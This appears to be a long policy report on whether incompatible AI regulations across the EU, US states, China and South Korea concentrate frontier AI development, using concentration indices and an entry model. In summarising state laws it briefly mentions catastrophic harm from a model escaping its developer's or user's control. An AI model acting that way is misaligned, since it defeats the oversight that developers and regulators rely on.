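# Do Incompatible AI Rules Concentrate Frontier Development in a Few Large Firms?

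## The question and how concentration is measured

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems available at a given time. They can write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Companies sell them worldwide, but individual governments set their own rules, and in the United States individual states often do too. The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems by risk and sets heavier duties for the riskier ones. Colorado began drawing up its own risk categories, and *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) counts such mismatched classifications among the biggest obstacles to making national AI rules work together. One worry is that only very large firms can afford to meet all the rules at once, which would leave fewer firms training frontier models.

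Politicians in the United States and Europe have argued that digital rules are harder for smaller firms to comply with. In his 2025 executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, President Trump objected to "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" that makes compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups". The order gives no figure for the cost. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, had gone further in *The Future of European Competitiveness*, his 2024 report for the European Commission. He concluded that only larger companies, often from outside the EU, have the money and the incentive to comply with Europe's digital rules, and that young technology firms may choose to stay out of the EU.

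In this report, a rule regime is the body of binding rules, official guidance and enforcement that one jurisdiction applies to AI developers. The definition includes guidance and enforcement because, even under identical statutes, a developer has to do the compliance work twice if two regulators interpret them differently and each requires its own proof. A frontier developer is an organisation that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the best current capability. Statutes often define this group by the computing power used in training, which can include more or fewer organisations.

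### The claim as a causal chain

The claim is that differences between rule regimes make serving several markets cost more than it would under a common rule. Small developers would be unable to afford the extra cost, or would lose customers because nobody is sure they comply. Large firms would pick up the share that small ones lose, leaving fewer developers at the frontier.

Each step in this argument can fail. Regimes that look different on paper may require much the same work. Even where they differ, one may include all the requirements of the others, so a developer that complies with the strictest also complies with the rest.

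Small developers may also be able to pay. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites one estimate that complying with the EU AI Act could take up to 17 percent of the total expense of an AI system, and another that puts the bill for some types of system as high as €400,000. A start-up with one product would feel either. A company about to spend $100 million on training a model would find €400,000 to be less than half a percent of its budget, and there is no obvious reason why the 17 percent should carry over to a project of that size. (Testing a frontier model for dangerous abilities surely costs more than documenting a hiring tool, so the smaller figure does not carry over neatly either.)

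Large firms also do not always gain the business that small firms lose. Customers may turn to a local supplier that has to comply with only one set of rules, or a large firm may decide that a market is not worth the trouble and leave.

Fewer small firms does not necessarily mean fewer frontier developers, though this is the easiest step in the argument to take for granted. *The Challenges of Balancing AI Compliance and Technological Innovations in Critical Sectors* (2026), a literature review, reports that smaller organisations face prohibitive compliance costs and may delay or abandon AI projects. But it covers sectors such as healthcare and energy, where small firms typically use AI and do not train frontier models, so many of them could close without changing the number of frontier developers. That number may also fall for reasons unrelated to law, such as the price of computing power.

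### Strict rules and different rules

People who make the claim usually conflate the complaint that the rules are strict with the complaint that they differ. Regulatory divergence refers only to differences between the regimes that apply to the same firm or product, however strict each regime is.

A hypothetical example shows why this matters. Suppose one strict rule applies worldwide and costs every developer $10 million a year to obey. Now suppose instead that there are five markets, each with its own mild rule that costs $2 million a year to obey, and that work done for one rule doesn't count toward the others. A developer that sells everywhere pays $10 million a year in both cases. That is half the revenue of a firm with $20 million in annual sales, but only 0.1% of the revenue of a firm with $10 billion. Nobody could tell from these firms' accounts whether the cost came from one strict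 rule or five mild ones.

The remedies differ, though. If the five governments settled on one of their mild rules and accepted each other's checks, the cost of compliance would drop from $10 million to $2 million. The strict worldwide rule is already uniform, so only a weaker rule or an exemption would help. Under five mild rules, a small firm can also stay in its home market, pay $2 million and perhaps survive, but staying home would not let it avoid the strict worldwide rule. Strictness therefore tends to eliminate small firms, while divergence tends to confine them to their home markets. An ordinary software company may be able to tolerate that confinement, but a would-be frontier developer is in a worse position because it has to recover an enormous training cost from the customers it can reach.

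Trade economists have drawn the same line for years. In the OECD's *Trade-Related International Regulatory Co-operation* (2016), a theoretical framework from the rich countries' economic organisation, the net welfare effect of a regulation is

W = D − T

where D is the domestic effect (the good the rule does, plus or minus what it does to the home market) and T is the cost that arises only because trading partners regulate differently. A very strict rule has a T of zero if every partner has the same one. The OECD divides T into the cost of adapting the product, the cost of proving that it complies, and the cost of finding out what the rules are.

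Researchers can also separate the two effects in data. Kox and Lejour (2005), in *Regulatory heterogeneity as obstacle for international services trade*, compared the service regulations of EU countries pair by pair and built an index of how far each pair differed. Their statistical model of trade included both this index and a separate measure of how heavily each country regulated. Larger differences were associated with less trade, even after accounting for how heavily each country regulated. They argued that the burden falls hardest on small and medium-sized firms, because qualifying for a new market often costs the same regardless of firm size. A later OECD paper, *Services Trade and Domestic Regulation*, used a similar model and found that regulatory differences reduce both entry into foreign markets and the trade that follows.

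These results support the early part of the chain, where differences raise costs and keep some firms from crossing borders. They do not test the later part, because both papers measure trade and entry rather than concentration. A market that foreign firms find hard to enter might have many small local suppliers or a single dominant one.

Strict rules can concentrate a market even when they don't diverge between jurisdictions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on research on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, to argue that uniform obligations burden small firms more than large ones. The political versions of the claim are therefore hard to test, because they combine strictness with divergence. Draghi blamed the overall "burden of regulation", which covers both the amount of European rules and their variety. Trump's order attacks state laws as both excessive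 and inconsistent, and its proposed remedy, a "minimally burdensome national standard", would change strictness and divergence together. If American start-ups then flourished, it would be very difficult to tell which change had helped them.

### Three kinds of divergence

Rules can diverge in several ways. The mildest is a duplicated duty, where two regimes impose the same duty in different forms and one product can satisfy both with extra paperwork or testing. According to the OECD, for example, a toy for small children has to withstand a compression test at 110 newtons in the EU and at 114 in Australia and Japan. A toy that withstands 114 newtons will also withstand 110, but its maker may still have to pay for a second certificate.

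Software that screens job applicants is the AI equivalent. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) describes three approaches to checking such software for bias. New York City requires employers to measure how often each demographic group is selected, Colorado's law calls for impact assessments without naming a metric, and the EU sets standards for the training data without defining fairness. A vendor can probably satisfy all three with one product and three sets of documents. But according to the paper, the approaches may favour incompatible definitions of fairness, in which case tuning the product for one regime would make it unsuitable for another.

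At that point the duty becomes a conflicting duty, meaning that no single product or course of conduct can meet both it and the other regime's duty. According to Trump's order, Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination" may force AI models to give false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. The order also directs the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require changes to truthful outputs. If the allegation about Colorado were right, one model could not comply with both the Colorado law and the federal ban, but the order cites no output that the Colorado law had actually made false.

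Both forms can occur within a single area of compliance. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a framework for companies that manage the identities and access rights of AI systems, rates how much the obligations of three jurisdictions conflict. It rates conflict as low for keeping records over a system's lifetime and naming a responsible owner, since all three jurisdictions require both. It rates conflict as high where the three make incompatible claims to authority beyond their own borders, which no international body exists to settle.

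Market closure means rules that keep foreign firms or products out of a market, however much they spend on compliance. Kox and Lejour class entry prohibitions separately from licences and qualifications because a prohibition limits quantity directly, while a licence adds a cost that a determined firm can pay. Akimitsu's study of concentration along the AI supply chain (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) describes a similar case among AI's raw materials. China refines almost all of the world's gallium, a metal used in some chips, and in 2024 it banned gallium exports to the United States. American buyers could not get around the ban by passing an audit or obtaining a certificate. A government that forbade its own companies to use any foreign-built model would close its market to foreign AI developers in the same way.

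The three forms may push concentration in different directions. A duplicated duty adds fixed compliance costs, which do not grow with sales. Large firms can bear these more easily, so duplication tends to reduce the number of firms. A conflicting duty forces a developer to build a second version or leave a market. Building a second version also favours firms that can afford it, but if a large firm leaves the market instead, its customers go to the firms that stay. Closure shuts out even the richest foreign firms. It can sustain a domestic developer that would have failed in open competition, so the world may have more frontier developers even though buyers in each closed market have fewer to choose from.

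### The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index

Concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market or an activity. Economists and competition authorities usually measure it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI, the sum of the squared market shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Each s is one firm's share in percentage points. The index runs from near 0, for a market of many tiny firms, to 10,000 for a single firm. If four firms hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of a market, the squares of their shares are 1,600, 900, 400 and 100, so the index is 3,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would have the same index, here about 3.3.

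US agencies call a market highly concentrated when it scores above 1,800. The Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the merger guidelines it issued with the FTC in 2023, notes that five equal firms score 2,000 and six score 1,667, so the threshold falls between five and six equal firms. A merger that adds more than 100 points in a market above the threshold is presumed illegal, though the companies can rebut that presumption. The threshold is a convention, which the agencies set at 1,800 in 1982, raised to 2,500 in 2010 and returned to 1,800 in 2023. The Global Legal Post's *United States Market Insights* reports that the second Trump administration kept the 2023 guidelines.

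When a firm leaves the market, the change in the index depends on who gains its customers. Suppose the 10 percent firm in the example gives up. If the market leader gains all its customers, the index rises by 800 points, to 3,800. If the 20 percent firm gains them, the index rises by only 400. If the firm that gives up had not yet sold anything, the index does not change. This is a problem here because the claim is largely about small developers and developers that never get started, and squaring the shares gives small firms almost no weight. A firm with 1 percent of the market adds one point out of 10,000. The Department of Justice allows a simple count of significant competitors instead, which it considers most useful when there is a wide gap between the main firms and the rest, or when shares are hard to measure. Frontier AI arguably meets both conditions.

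Shares are hard to measure here because it is unclear what to take shares of. Akimitsu gets an index of about 1,150 from usage, about 490 from the number of frontier models each organisation released, and more than 5,000 from the same releases grouped by country. These results are compatible because they measure different things. Usage figures reflect what customers choose, but these came from one platform that routes requests to many models, and its customers may not resemble the wider market. A release count gives a model that nobody uses the same weight as one with a billion users, and it depends heavily on how broadly the counter defines "frontier". Grouping by country raises the index even if no developer's share changes. Ten equal developers score 1,000, but if five are American and five Chinese, the two countries score 5,000.

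The same change can raise or lower measured concentration, depending on where the market's boundary is drawn. Suppose two countries of equal size each have one developer, and the stronger developer holds 70 percent of both markets while the weaker holds 30 percent. The index is 5,800 both within each country and worldwide. If each country then shuts out the other's developer, the index rises to 10,000 within each country but falls to 5,000 worldwide, because each firm now holds 50 percent of the combined market. Whether closure has concentrated AI development therefore depends on whether the question is about a buyer's choices or the number of viable developers in the world.

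A high concentration index also does not establish market power, which is a firm's ability to raise prices or worsen its terms without losing so many customers that doing so becomes unprofitable. Akimitsu cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that concentration can rise because efficient firms win customers, even when competition has not weakened. Two developers that compete for every contract may have little market power, while one of twenty may have a good deal over customers who cannot easily switch. Market shares are the same whether compliance costs or a better model drove a rival out, so a rise in the index after a new law is weak evidence that the law caused it until someone compares the market with a similar one that the law did not affect.

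## Where AI rule regimes overlap, conflict and converge

Divergent rules can push firms out only if the rules actually diverge, and much of that can be checked in the texts of the laws. At the end of 2026, the six regimes that matter most to frontier developers are those of the European Union, California, New York, Illinois, China and South Korea. Some of their duties have not yet taken effect. California's law has applied since January 2026, but New York's takes effect in January 2027 and the main parts of Illinois's in January 2028.

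### What each regime requires

The EU's AI Act requires the maker of any general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, adopt a policy for obeying EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Makers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act describes these four duties broadly, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, in which the Washington think tank CSIS compares nine sets of frontier AI rules and commitments. The details are in a voluntary Code of Practice.

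The EU duties began to apply in August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to fine developers that breach them. Models already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The simplification package that the Commission proposed in November 2025 aimed mainly to delay the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, and it left the frontier duties in place.

The EU's AI rules have little enforcement history. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes two incidents from 2026, one involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages, and the other an Australian government health portal. OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident and has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about the Australian breach. The institute suspects this is partly due to uncertainty about the scope of the reporting duty. Both incidents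 happened before the Commission could issue fines, so they are weak evidence of how strict it will be.

California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 closely resemble one another. Each requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, which explains how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks. Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from a model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaping its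 developer's or user's control. California and New York use essentially the same definition.

China regulates services more than models. Its 2023 interim measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent banned content, such as calls to overthrow the state. A service that could influence public opinion needs a security assessment and a filing with the authorities. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content with visible notices and hidden metadata.

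South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Developers of the largest models must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, set up a system for responding to safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry. Large foreign firms must appoint a local representative. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised to wait at least a year before imposing any.

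Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's client alert, compares the three state laws. The table below adds the other regimes. The EU entries on safety frameworks, incident deadlines and outside checks come from the voluntary Code of Practice.

| Duty | EU | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) | Illinois (SB 315) | China | South Korea |
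|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Sent to the AI Office; summary published where needed | Published | Published | Published, from 2028 | No equivalent | Risk assessment sent to ministry |
| Incident reports | 2 to 15 days, by type of harm | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at risk | Prompt report of illegal content | No fixed deadline |
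| Outside checks | Outside testing of the model, with exceptions | None | None | Yearly compliance audit, from 2028 | Security assessment | None |
| Training data | Public summary | None; a separate law requires a summary | None | None | Explained to regulators during inspections | None for frontier models as such |
| Content | Marking of AI output | None; a separate law covers labelling | None | None | Banned content; visible and hidden labels | Labels on AI output |
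| Registration | Notice to the AI Office | None | Every two years | Every year | Filing | Local representative for large foreign firms |

### Duplicated duties

Most of the differences in the table are duplicated duties. In incident reporting, for example, a developer can meet every regime's deadlines by adopting the shortest one for each kind of incident. No regime has the shortest deadline for every kind. The EU code allows two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, where New York allows three, but it allows ten days after a death.

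Differing definitions of a reportable incident probably cause developers more work than differing deadlines. Suppose thieves copy a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and nobody is hurt. Illinois counts stolen weights as a critical safety incident only if death or injury results. Under the EU code, the theft would probably count as a serious cybersecurity breach, which the developer must report within five days. The developer needs staff who know both definitions and can file different forms with different authorities, but it doesn't have to change the model.

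A developer can use largely the same safety framework under each regime. All the American laws cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, serious crimes by models and loss of control. The EU adds risks to society, such as large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights. A developer that enters the EU market must therefore test for more risks, and may have to reduce risks that the American laws do not cover. After that, it can sell the same model in all of these places. Model reports are even easier to share across regimes. Illinois accepts the required information as part of a model card, the document that many developers already publish with a new model, so one card could plausibly serve several regimes.

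New York and Illinois also require large developers to register, disclose their owners, addresses and contacts, and pay a share of the state's cost of running the scheme. Illinois requires renewal every year and New York every two years. Neither state gains much from having its own version of the form, but this duplication seems very unlikely to determine whether a company trains a frontier model.

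### Outside audits and copyright

Outside audits are a larger difference. From 2028 Illinois will require each large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must see unredacted documents, assess the developer's internal controls and describe any serious departures from the law's requirements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

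The EU code also provides for outside evaluators, but they evaluate the model, whereas the Illinois auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law and its own framework. One report is therefore unlikely to satisfy both regimes. The EU code lets a developer skip outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already considered safe, or if the developer cannot find suitable experts. CCIA, a technology industry association, cited that flexibility when it argued against an audit requirement in New York, saying the requirement would add inflexible costs without making models safer.

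Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of auditors at first, because financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety and AI researchers may lack audit experience or independence. The shortage could raise audit prices for every developer. But most of the cost of the Illinois audit would come from its strictness rather than from duplication, because no other state requires an audit.

A few duties affect how models are trained. EU copyright rules let rights holders opt their works out of text and data mining, and the AI Act requires developers to have a policy for respecting those opt-outs. According to the Act's recitals, this applies to any model sold in the EU, wherever the company trained it. Paperwork can't remove a work from a trained model, so a developer that ignored the opt-outs might have to train a different model for Europe, which would be far more expensive than filing an extra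 form.

Even so, the duties don't conflict, because American copyright law may permit a company to train on some works that European authors have reserved, but doesn't require it to. A company that respects the reservations from the start can sell the same model in the United States and Europe. The model may be somewhat worse for the missing data, and a rival that stays out of Europe may gain an advantage, but these effects again come from the strictness of the European rule.

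### Conflict and closure

China's content rules come closest to a true conflict. They too are mostly restrictions, and a heavily censored chatbot would not break SB 53 or any other American frontier law. But a July 2025 executive order requires US federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and a model that refuses to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre would probably not qualify.

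A developer can usually deal with this at deployment by putting different filters around the same underlying model, but filters may not always be enough. China's 2023 measures require a provider that finds illegal content to correct the problem through steps such as further training of the model. A 2024 technical standard also told providers to reject any training data source in which more than 5 percent of the material was illegal or harmful. A company that followed that standard closely might end up with a separate model for China.

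The question is largely theoretical for American developers, since OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their chatbots in mainland China. The 2024 standard also required companies that build on someone else's foundation model to use one already filed with the authorities. If the authorities will not accept filings for foreign models, this requirement closes the market to those models.

Governments can also close markets by restricting whom their own companies can serve. CSIS reports that in June 2026 the US government issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable.

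The EU, China and South Korea all require some form of marking on AI-generated content. The technical formats differ, but this is another duplicated duty that developers can meet at deployment, by attaching the right label when they deliver an image or a piece of text.

### The pull towards similarity

New York nearly adopted a much more distinctive law. The bill that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and replaced "critical harm" with California's concept of catastrophic risk. The ban was the provision most likely to force a developer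 to change a model for New York or withhold it there. The remaining provisions mostly require developers to document, publish and report information.

Illinois then copied most of the same text. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common model for state regulation, while another law firm's alert, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), says the act adds to "an emerging patchwork". Both descriptions have some merit, but Latham & Watkins tells its clients that compliance programmes built for California and New York should need "only modest adjustments" for the duties Illinois shares with those states. I'd give that judgment some weight, because law firms sell compliance advice and have little reason to understate the work involved.

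Joseph Dunne goes further in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026), arguing that the three laws look deliberately coordinated. California supplies the transparency rules, New York adds faster incident reporting and an oversight office, and Illinois adds the audit. He thinks that together they form a coherent regime that brings American regulation close to the EU's AI Act. He expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard everywhere, as global companies did with the GDPR.

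Dunne's case is stronger on the states than on Europe. His comparison with the EU relies mainly on its rules for high-risk systems, under which a manufacturer can declare that its own product complies. Frontier models come under a separate chapter of the Act, which he concedes does not follow the product-safety model. CSIS's duty-by-duty comparison is better evidence. CSIS found four measures in all nine frameworks it examined: a safety framework, some publication of it, risk assessment and risk mitigation. It also found that the EU covers more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any current state law.

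CSIS attributes the similarity more to the people involved than to Europe exporting its rules. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, supported an earlier California bill and then chaired a working group on the EU code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford helped lead another of the code's working groups and co-wrote the report that shaped SB 53. The same few companies lobbied in each place, and many had already adopted similar safety practices. The shared requirements grew out of what the largest firms were already doing, which makes the convergence less surprising and perhaps less reassuring for small developers.

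The template has some support on the American right. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

States can still apply similar statutes differently. New York's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, while California's technology department can only recommend changes to definitions. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, California still has to decide how detailed a safety framework should be. If officials in three states decide this differently, a developer may need three frameworks under nearly identical laws.

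### The federal dispute

Congress could replace the state laws with a single standard. Its first serious attempt to override them, a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, would have put little in their place. The moratorium was in a draft of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a package of President Trump's priorities, until the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it in July 2025.

Trump then issued Executive Order 14365 in December 2025, which told the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal grants. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, found no sign by mid-June 2026 that the administration had sued a state or withheld money under the order. The threat may still have worked in some states. Dunne credits it with helping to narrow or roll back legislation in Colorado,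 Utah and Texas, though it did not stop the three frontier laws.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Its frontier rules closely follow the three state laws, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* shows. But it would require audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), while Illinois requires one a year. The draft would therefore make the rules more uniform but stricter on audits, so a small developer could pay more under the single standard than under separate state laws.

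The draft drew criticism from both parties, and Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law. In October, Londono (2026) argued in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI Framework* that any federal framework must preempt state laws, because a patchwork is costly and confusing. Adam Thierer made a similar case at a congressional hearing on a nationwide AI strategy, citing the Colorado governor's complaint that his own state's AI law would create a complex compliance regime. The Colorado law is a fair example of a burdensome state law, but it concerns discrimination in uses such as hiring, so it is poor evidence that the three frontier laws conflict.

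After the November 2026 elections, Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. The patchwork of state laws will probably survive, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), though a federal standard may follow. Londono points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy* (2026) that any strict bill would still have to get past Trump's veto. If federal rules do pass, all three state frontier laws would let developers meet some state duties by complying with equivalent federal rules, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026).

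### How far the rules are incompatible

In the comparison above, no two duties under the frontier rules of the EU, the three American states and South Korea require opposite things of the same model. These rules are better described as repetitive than incompatible. "Incompatible" does fit market closure, and it fits China's content rules when a developer also wants to sell to the US government. Few frontier developers face that conflict, because few sell in both places.

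These rules could change quickly. On November 18, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom proposed baseline safety standards, mandatory outside oversight, emergency powers to shut down AI systems, and a cap on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes the plan as part of a wider Californian push. A shutdown power had seemed politically unviable only months earlier, when CSIS noted that none of the newer state bills it examined contained one.

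A California cap on AI self-improvement would impose far more than paperwork, because a developer would have to either follow it worldwide or pay to train two models. No government requires companies to let AI improve itself, so a developer could obey the cap everywhere without breaking another law. The cap would be very strict, but it would conflict with another government's rules only if that government required what California had forbidden.

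## How fixed compliance costs reduce the number of firms

Economists often work out how many firms a market can support by comparing a new firm's expected profit with the cost of entering. Each new firm lowers every firm's profit, so firms keep entering until the next one would lose money. A fixed compliance cost raises the cost of entering, so fewer firms can break even. The size of the reduction depends on how large the compliance cost is relative to the other costs of entering.

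### The free-entry model

The simplest version builds on a theory of competition that the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot published in 1838. Suppose buyers will pay a price

P = a − bQ

where Q is the total amount that firms sell, a is the price at which nobody buys, and b is how fast the price falls as firms sell more. Every firm has the same fixed cost F and the same marginal cost c, the cost of supplying one more unit. Each chooses the quantity that earns it the most, given what the others sell. With n firms, each sells (a − c)/(b(n + 1)), and the price settles at (a − c)/(n + 1) above marginal cost. Multiplying these two and subtracting the fixed cost gives each firm's profit:

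profit = (a − c)² / (b(n + 1)²) − F

Firms enter until that profit reaches zero, which happens when

n + 1 = (a − c) / √(bF)

If compliance raises the fixed cost by a fraction g, from F to F(1 + g), then n + 1 is multiplied by 1/√(1 + g). Because of the square root, n + 1 falls less than proportionally as the fixed cost rises. When a firm leaves, the remaining firms each sell more at a higher price, so their profits recover quickly and fewer firms have to leave.

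In this invented example, six firms just break even before any rules take effect. Five regimes then each impose $70 million in compliance costs on every firm. Work done for one regime doesn't count toward the others, so each firm pays $350 million to comply with all five.

| Cost of entry before compliance | Firms with no rules | Firms with one regime ($70 million) | Firms with five regimes ($350 million) |
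|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 6 | 5.95 | 5.8 |
| $50 million | 6 | 3.5 | 1.5 |

The rules are the same in both rows. In the first row, the full compliance cost adds 7 percent to the cost of entry (g = 0.07), and the market hardly changes. In the second, it adds 700 percent (g = 7), and most of the firms disappear. Whether $350 million is a large cost therefore depends on what else a firm has to buy. A developer that spends billions on computing power is much closer to the first row.

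The middle column separates the effect of strictness from that of divergence. A single common rule would cost $70 million, so the other $280 million comes from divergence. Where entry is cheap, the common rule alone removes 2.5 firms and the four extra regimes remove another two. Where entry costs $5 billion, divergence accounts for more of the reduction than the common rule does, but the total reduction is very small.

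A market cannot hold 5.8 firms. If it could support between six and seven firms before the rules, a 7 percent rise in entry costs would drive out the sixth only if the starting figure was below about 6.24. The chance of that is roughly one in four if every starting figure in that range is equally likely. Losing the sixth firm would take the market over the US threshold for high concentration. A small cost can therefore raise concentration noticeably, though it usually will not.

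The same formula applies if firms retreat to their home markets. Suppose rules split the original six-firm market into two equal halves, and each firm can serve only one. Halving the number of buyers doubles b, so each half supports just under four firms. The world then has almost eight firms, although each buyer can choose from fewer than before.

### What the model leaves out

Every firm in the model is identical, so none gains from the rules. The economists Macedoni and Weinberger, writing in ProMarket, consider firms that differ in profitability. A rule that raises every firm's fixed costs drives out the least profitable ones, and their customers go to the survivors. The largest firms can earn more from the extra customers than they spend on compliance. In 2009, when Congress debated whether the Food and Drug Administration should regulate tobacco, the market leader Philip Morris was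 the loudest supporter, while R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard opposed the bill.

To find out whether this was typical, Macedoni and Weinberger used machine learning to classify more than 20,000 lobbying reports. A firm at the 75th percentile of sales was 12 percentage points more likely to support restrictive regulation than one at the 25th with the same amount of capital. Among firms of equal size, those with heavy physical investment tended to oppose it. Frontier developers are hard to place on this evidence because they have valuable software and, in many cases, large commitments to data centres. Macedoni and Weinberger also found that small firms close more often in industries where regulation increases, but say this doesn't prove that regulation is the cause.

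The model also assumes that every firm is deciding whether to enter, but an incumbent has already spent much of its entry cost and can't get it back. It will stay as long as its revenue covers the costs it could still avoid. In the $5 billion example, an incumbent that has trained its AI model would lose $5 billion in operating profit if it left to avoid a $350 million compliance bill, so all six would stay at least until they had to pay for the next model. A newcomer would enter only if it expected to earn at least $5.35 billion. New rules may therefore stop start-ups from entering well before they push incumbents out. In the $50 million example, sunk costs make little difference because each of the six firms earns only $50 million before fixed costs, far less than the compliance bill. The market could still support only about 1.6 of them.

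Finally, the model treats compliance as a known cost and leaves out the risk that a regulator will reject a developer's reading of the rules. Suppose a rule carries a 2 percent chance each year of a $50 million penalty. The expected cost is $1 million a year, but a start-up with $20 million in the bank would not survive the penalty, so its investors may treat the rule as costing far more than that. This risk can increase with each additional regime even when the compliance work does not, since each regulator may interpret the same safety framework differently.

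### When a firm can build to one standard

In the illustration, a developer pays the full $70 million five times. Costs add up this way when each regime requires its own auditor, test method or version of the product. If one regime's requirements include all the others, a developer can build once to the strictest standard and pay only for extra filings. If those filings cost $5 million for each additional regime, the total is $90 million instead of $350 million, and the market with $50 million entry costs supports 3.2 firms instead of 1.5.

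Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way companies apply EU rules to what they sell in the rest of the world. In her account, this happens when the EU market is too large to give up, EU regulators are able and willing to enforce strict rules, and the people or products they regulate can't easily move out of their reach. Making separate versions for different markets must also cost more than following the strict rule everywhere.

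For AI, that last condition holds for rules on training data, because a second frontier model would cost so much, but not for content filters and labels, which a developer can vary by country. In both cases, an extra regime adds fairly little cost. Compliance is expensive when regimes require separate checks, such as the audit that Illinois will require, or when their rules for training itself differ.

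A developer that builds one model to the strictest rule and sells it everywhere, as the Brussels effect predicts, avoids most of the cost of differing rules. It still bears the cost of meeting the strictest rule, even in markets that don't require it. A small developer can avoid that cost too by selling only in lenient markets, if they bring in enough revenue to pay for its model.

The strictest standard may also come from combining several governments' laws. A developer that wants one procedure for reporting incidents, for example, has to use the shortest deadlines from all of them, which makes the procedure stricter than any single law requires. A standard that governments negotiate together could also be strict if influential firms lobby for it. Macedoni and Weinberger point out that the firms with the most influence may prefer costly rules, although people who debate international harmonisation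 usually expect corporate lobbying to weaken them.

### Evidence from overlapping agencies

The closest direct test of divergence looks at US federal agencies, several of which often regulate the same subject. In *Regulatory Fragmentation*, Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova (2025) measured this overlap using the Federal Register, the government's official daily journal. They used software to sort the notices, proposed rules and final rules published between 1994 and 2019 into 100 topics. For each topic, they calculated the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index of the agencies' shares of the words, on a scale from 0 to 1, and subtracted it from one, so a higher score means more overlap. If the Federal Reserve writes 95 percent of the words on a topic and the Securities and Exchange Commission writes 5 percent, the topic scores 0.095. If each writes half, it scores 0.5.

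Each listed company then got a score based on how much of its annual report dealt with each topic. Banks deal with only a few topics, but they score high because many agencies share those topics. Medical firms score low even though they deal with more topics. The statistical model compares each company with itself over time and with others in its industry in the same year.

The model also controls for how many words agencies published on the company's topics, to hold the amount of regulation constant while the number of regulators varies. But word counts are a poor measure of strictness. *Regulatory Costs and Market Power* (Singla, 2023) found that the length of a US rule does not predict its cost. Some of the effect that Kalmenovitz and colleagues attribute to overlap may therefore come from stricter rules.

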